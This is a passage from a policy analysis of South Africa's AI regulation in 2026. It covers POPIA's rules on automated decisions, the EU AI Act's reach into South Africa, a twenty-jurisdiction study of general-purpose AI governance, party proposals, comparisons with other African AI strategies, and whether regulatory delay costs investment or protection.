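Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, similarly found that South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt already had relevant rules on data protection, finance, cybersecurity and corporate governance. They found that the main problem was often fragmented rules rather than a lack of them.

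Their study also identifies duties that come from the EU's AI Act, which South African ministers do not control. The Act can apply to a company outside Europe if people in the EU use its system's output. If a firm in Johannesburg calculates a credit score and a European lender relies on it, the firm may have to meet the EU's requirements for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027. Even where the Act does not apply, European customers may write contracts that require evidence of testing and human oversight. Some South African companies may therefore follow detailed AI rules for European customers years before South Africa requires them to.

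### Twenty jurisdictions and one empty row

In August 2026, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, reported that South Africa had no provisions directed at general-purpose AI. This is AI that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. By "middle powers" they mean places that do not host a developer of the most advanced models but still matter as markets or rule-makers. They looked for four kinds of provision:

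- duties to assess risks that could disrupt a whole sector or society
- ways of testing models or checking claims about them
- prohibitions, and ways of detecting breaches
- duties to report serious incidents

South Africa was the only jurisdiction with nothing under any of the four headings.

The finding depends on a narrow test. A law, guideline or strategy counted if it defined its subject as general-purpose AI or a recognised type such as generative AI, or if it responded to risks specific to such systems. Losing control of an AI system and AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always qualified as such risks. A law written in general terms could also count, but only if it targeted a harm such as voice cloning and expressly covered AI-generated material.

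POPIA fails this test because section 71 applies to any automated profiling, including a simple points formula from the 1990s. The Cybercrimes Act seems to fail it too, because it protects victims of sexual deepfakes by covering "simulated" intimate images but does not mention AI. The study's row can therefore be empty even though borrowers and job applicants already have legal rights. The study also leaves out court judgments, defence and voluntary promises by companies.

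Schwab and colleagues recorded a provision as absent only after a researcher had searched the country's statute book, regulators' guidance and strategy documents, and an outside expert had checked the result. They describe an absence as the documented result of this procedure, not as proof that the country's law contains no such provision. In South Africa, the only candidate was the April 2026 draft policy, which Malatsi had withdrawn before the search began in June.

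South Africa is also less of an outlier than it appears from its empty row. Only 22% of the provisions in the study were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Kenya had provisions in all four areas but none in binding law, so for now a model developer in California has few more enforceable duties of this kind there than in South Africa.

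If a popular chatbot gave thousands of South Africans the same dangerous medical advice, each injured person might have a claim. But individual claims would be a slow way to discover a fault affecting so many people, and the study found no rule requiring the developer to report it to the state.

### Four ways to fill the gaps

The first option is to rely on existing law and enforce it better. DLA Piper favoured this where possible, to avoid duplicate rules, and said the government should build on systems that had developed over time, such as POPIA. This is the quickest option, since regulators can issue codes and guidance under powers they already have. But guidance cannot create a right that is missing from the Act, such as a guaranteed human review.

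Khusela Sangoni-Diko, the portfolio committee's chair, also wants to keep the existing regulators, but would coordinate them more closely and adapt the rules as AI changes. She told a symposium in July that there is no universal model for regulating AI. According to Mzekandaba, she said that only 33 of 178 countries had passed AI legislation, most of them in the EU. Since the EU's 27 members share one AI Act, very few governments have written such a law independently, so South Africa's lack of one is normal.

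She also described the state and private companies as "co-architects" of AI governance. Companies know their own systems best, but she was speaking at an event held by Naspers and Prosus, two large technology investors that would have to follow the resulting rules. People like the rejected applicant in Durban would also need a role in governing AI.

A dedicated AI Act would go further. TechCentral reported a proposal for one in November, but it is unclear who made it or which duties the Act would contain, and nobody appears to have introduced a Bill. The committee would not have to wait for Malatsi to do so, because the Constitution allows ministers, parliamentary committees and individual MPs to introduce Bills.

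ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026) reports that Nokuthula Olorunju, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Cape Town, calls for the country to abandon its "wait-and-see" approach and adopt a binding framework rooted in the Constitution. Her argument is strongest where existing law gives people no right to enforce. It is weaker where a right exists but nobody enforces it, because a new Act would do little to fix that unless it came with staff and money.

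An AI Act drafted before the policy could also be weak, because the Presidency's guide warns that Bills without a policy behind them tend to be. MPs could reduce that risk by starting with a narrow amendment to section 71. It could require organisations to disclose automated decisions, guarantee a review by a person with the power to change the result, and cover cases in which an official merely confirms the software's recommendation. That would help the job applicant without requiring MPs to first decide how to classify every AI system in the country.

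The DA, Malatsi's party, published its position in July 2026. It wants a Cyber Commissioner to oversee AI, and laws with risk levels like the EU's. The laws would protect people against algorithmic discrimination, give artists rights over their likeness, and require AI-generated content to be labelled. Guidelines and supervised testing schemes would serve as "interim guardrails" while Parliament wrote the laws.

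Parts of the DA's paper are hard to reconcile with each other. The party welcomes the 2024 framework but also complains that it "overregulates the industry", although the framework imposed no binding rules. It then proposes a new regulator and EU-style legislation, which would regulate the industry far more. Parts of the paper are also out of date. It describes GPT-4, released in 2023, as the most powerful chatbot ever developed, and its claim that AI will create almost twice as many jobs as it displaces comes from a 2018 World Economic Forum forecast.

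The choice of regulator is a bigger problem. The DA designed the Cyber Commissioner in 2023 to deal with cybersecurity, and would require the commissioner to have expertise in that field. A cybersecurity expert may know little about judging whether recruitment software treats mothers fairly. The DA concedes that the mandate may need changing and that the state may lack the skills to carry it out.

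Creating the office through the DA's Bill would also require amending the Constitution, which needs 267 of the 400 votes in the National Assembly. The ANC has 159 seats and the DA 87, so together they would still be 21 votes short. Ordinary legislation on bias, likeness and labelling needs only a simple majority, so those proposals are much more realistic than the commissioner.

### Are other African countries ahead?

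According to DLA Piper, Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia have adopted national AI policies. Egypt published its first strategy in 2021, and Rwanda adopted its policy in 2023. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy followed in July 2024 and called on member states to develop their own.

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, compared African strategies and frameworks by reading each document and rating it against set criteria.

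| Document from | Tone | Attention to safety and risk |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium |
| Rwanda | Instrumental (AI as a tool that needs managing) | Medium to high |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium to high |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium to high |

All five put a high emphasis on development. The authors rated only South Africa's and Morocco's documents as cautious, yet South Africa scored lower on safety than the more enthusiastic Ghana, so a cautious tone does not guarantee detailed safeguards. The ratings are two readers' judgments of what governments wrote, not of what they did. The authors also warn that such documents often promise more than a state can carry out.

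Iluobe and Selvan found that most governments concentrated on risks that are already visible, such as disinformation, bias and job losses, and wrote little about the concentration of power in a few AI companies or about advanced systems that people might fail to control. South Africa would have learned little about those subjects by copying its neighbours.

Rwanda, Egypt and Ghana are ahead in that companies and officials there can read what the government intends, but their citizens do not necessarily have more rights. A strategy is not binding in Egypt or South Africa, and Okoro and Radeljić found that fragmented rules remained a problem in Egypt despite its national AI programme. A South African who asks a lender to explain a refusal can rely on an Act of Parliament, which is more useful to her than a strategy.

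### Does delay cost investment or protection?

There is little evidence that delay has driven away investment. DLA Piper, citing research for the African Union's strategy, reported that South Africa has more organisations working on AI innovation than any other African country. Those organisations established themselves without a national policy, and Microsoft announced its R5.4 billion investment without one. Delay may still have done harm, since South Africa has one of the continent's largest economies and might have attracted more investment with clearer rules.

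The DA's evidence does not settle the matter either. The party cites an international index of governments' readiness for AI, which ranked South Africa 77th and scored it much lower on governance than on data and infrastructure. But countries earn points on the index for having a national AI strategy, so the ranking partly reflects the lack of a policy. It does not show that this lack matters to investors. A better test would compare investment in Rwanda and Egypt before and after they adopted their policies with investment in similar countries that had none.

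Uncertainty probably matters most to companies that might need a licence for high-risk AI, which DCDT listed as an option in April. A start-up that sells medical software cannot budget for a licence without knowing whether it will be introduced. Cabinet could remove some of this uncertainty by announcing a decision on licensing before the rest of the policy is ready.

Delay more clearly harms protection, because DCDT planned to issue new regulations only after the policy. Meanwhile, companies are buying recruitment and scoring software, and changing a system already in use is more expensive than setting requirements before the purchase.

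But much of this harm is avoidable. The Information Regulator can issue a code on automated decisions, and the labour minister can publish a code of good practice on recruitment software under the Employment Equity Act. Neither has to wait for Cabinet to adopt an AI policy. If the applicant in Durban still cannot find out in 2028 that a program rejected her, inaction by the regulator and the minister will be part of the reason, along with DCDT's slow redraft.
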